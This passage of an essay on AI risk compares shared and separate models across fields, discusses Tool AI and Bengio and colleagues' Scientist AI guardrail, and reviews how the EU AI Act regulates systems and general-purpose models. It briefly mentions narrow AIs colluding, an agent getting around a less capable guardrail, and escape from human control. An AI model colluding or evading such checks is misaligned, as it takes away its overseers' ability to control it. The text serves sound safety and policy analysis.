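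A general model also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose that four fields each use a separate AI, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of having a harmful goal. The chance that at least one field has a harmful AI is 7.8 per cent, but the chance that all four do is only about one in six million. If the fields instead share one model that has the same goal in every field, both chances are 2 per cent.

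The average number of affected fields is 0.08 whether the fields share a model or use separate ones. A shared model is less likely to cause trouble in at least one field, but far more likely to cause it in all four at once. That could be much worse than four separate failures, because people often rely on one part of society to help when another fails. For example, people can't easily use a bank's AI to investigate the army's if both run on the same model.

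### Narrow systems and systems without goals

One response is to stop trying to build a single powerful agent that works in every field. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He proposes "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as people can control it and it doesn't have all three at superhuman levels. For example, a system might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to do much else or to act without approval.

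Aguirre would regulate systems in tiers according to their risk. He would also cap the computing power developers may use and hold them strictly liable, even if they had been careful, for harm from systems that combine the three properties. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. These rules depend more on an AI's properties than on its field, so a narrow military tool might face lighter rules than an autonomous general assistant used in a hospital.

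Keeping AI as a tool would be easier in some fields than in others. A mathematician can wait a day before approving the next step, and so can many doctors. A trading firm may lose money if it waits a second, and a missile defence system may have to respond before a person could understand the warning. The people paying for AI are therefore likely to push hardest to remove human approval in war and trading.

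*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions available to a system. It claims that dangerous agency requires all three, so eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The four-factor model has the same structure, since the product is zero if any factor is zero. But the paper also treats the three properties as matters of degree, and in practice developers may be able to reduce them but not eliminate them.

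Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow agents as one option. Developers could train a system on limited data for one task, or extract a smaller specialist from a general model, and then restrict what it can do. A driving system would control only a car, and a drug-discovery system only its laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe enough to use if their abilities were sufficiently limited, but they warn that narrow AIs could collude. For example, a trading system with money and a laboratory system with chemicals could be more dangerous if they worked together.

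Another argument for narrow systems is that complete generality is expensive. But narrowness doesn't prevent people from misusing them. For example, a system that predicts which molecules are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them can also help a murderer find one.

The main proposal from Bengio and colleagues is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its first part would produce theories about what causes the things people observe, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. Its second part would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. This is roughly how AIXI predicts, without the component that chooses actions to earn rewards.

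Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. Suppose a medical agent wants to double a patient's dose and two theories fit the evidence. The first has a weight of 70 per cent and implies a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. The second has a weight of 30 per cent and implies a 40 per cent risk. A system that trusted only the better theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Scientist AI would average them:

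$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.127$$

If the hospital's limit were 5 per cent, the guardrail would block the dose (all these numbers are invented). A hospital, an army and a bank could use the same guardrail with different limits. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get around it.

A system without goals would make the first factor very small if it worked as intended. Heylighen's argument about the frame problem gives one reason to doubt that it would, because a mind with no preferences might not know which of countless possible theories deserve attention. Users' questions would provide some direction, but a useful scientist also has to notice questions nobody thought to ask. Another reason is that, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have tried the relevant methods only on short theories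 within particular subjects and have yet to show that they work on a larger scale.

People could also add goals to an AI that was designed without them. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answers. Armstrong used almost the same arrangement, an oracle connected to an AI with any goal, to argue for the orthogonality thesis. His argument that such a system is possible also describes how to build one, so safety engineers would need to guard against it. The risk would depend on the field, because a trading firm has more to gain than a mathematics department from acting immediately on good predictions.

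They suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could refuse questions whose answers are too likely to cause harm. They also accept that technical measures can't remove these risks without laws and international agreements.

### How European law divides AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. Sorting systems by risk depends heavily on the field. Sorting models by capability partly answers the objection that one model now serves many fields.

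The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that an AI system's level of risk depends on its intended purpose. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. It can also count because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Neither page gives stock trading or mathematical research as an example.

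Providers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet requirements for human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and other matters before putting them on the market. In the four-factor model, these duties mainly strengthen safeguards. They don't directly address the chance of a harmful goal, because a system's category depends on what its provider intends it to do, and an AI with a different final goal would still be in the same category.

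The main high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to postpone them after delays in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament, they will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. For example, an AI feature that only makes a medical device more convenient no longer counts as one just because it is inside the device.

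The Act doesn't cover military AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. National security is the responsibility of member states, which may have their own rules, so the exclusion doesn't mean that European lawmakers consider military AI safer than medical AI. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, and the same surveillance system might serve both.

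General-purpose models have separate rules that do not depend on the field. The European Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic arithmetic operations, though it can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. These risks include help with biological or chemical attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. Providers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. A company that supplied such a model to both a hospital and an army would have these duties for the model itself. The hospital's system might also have to meet the high-risk rules, while a version used only by the army would be exempt from the rules for systems.
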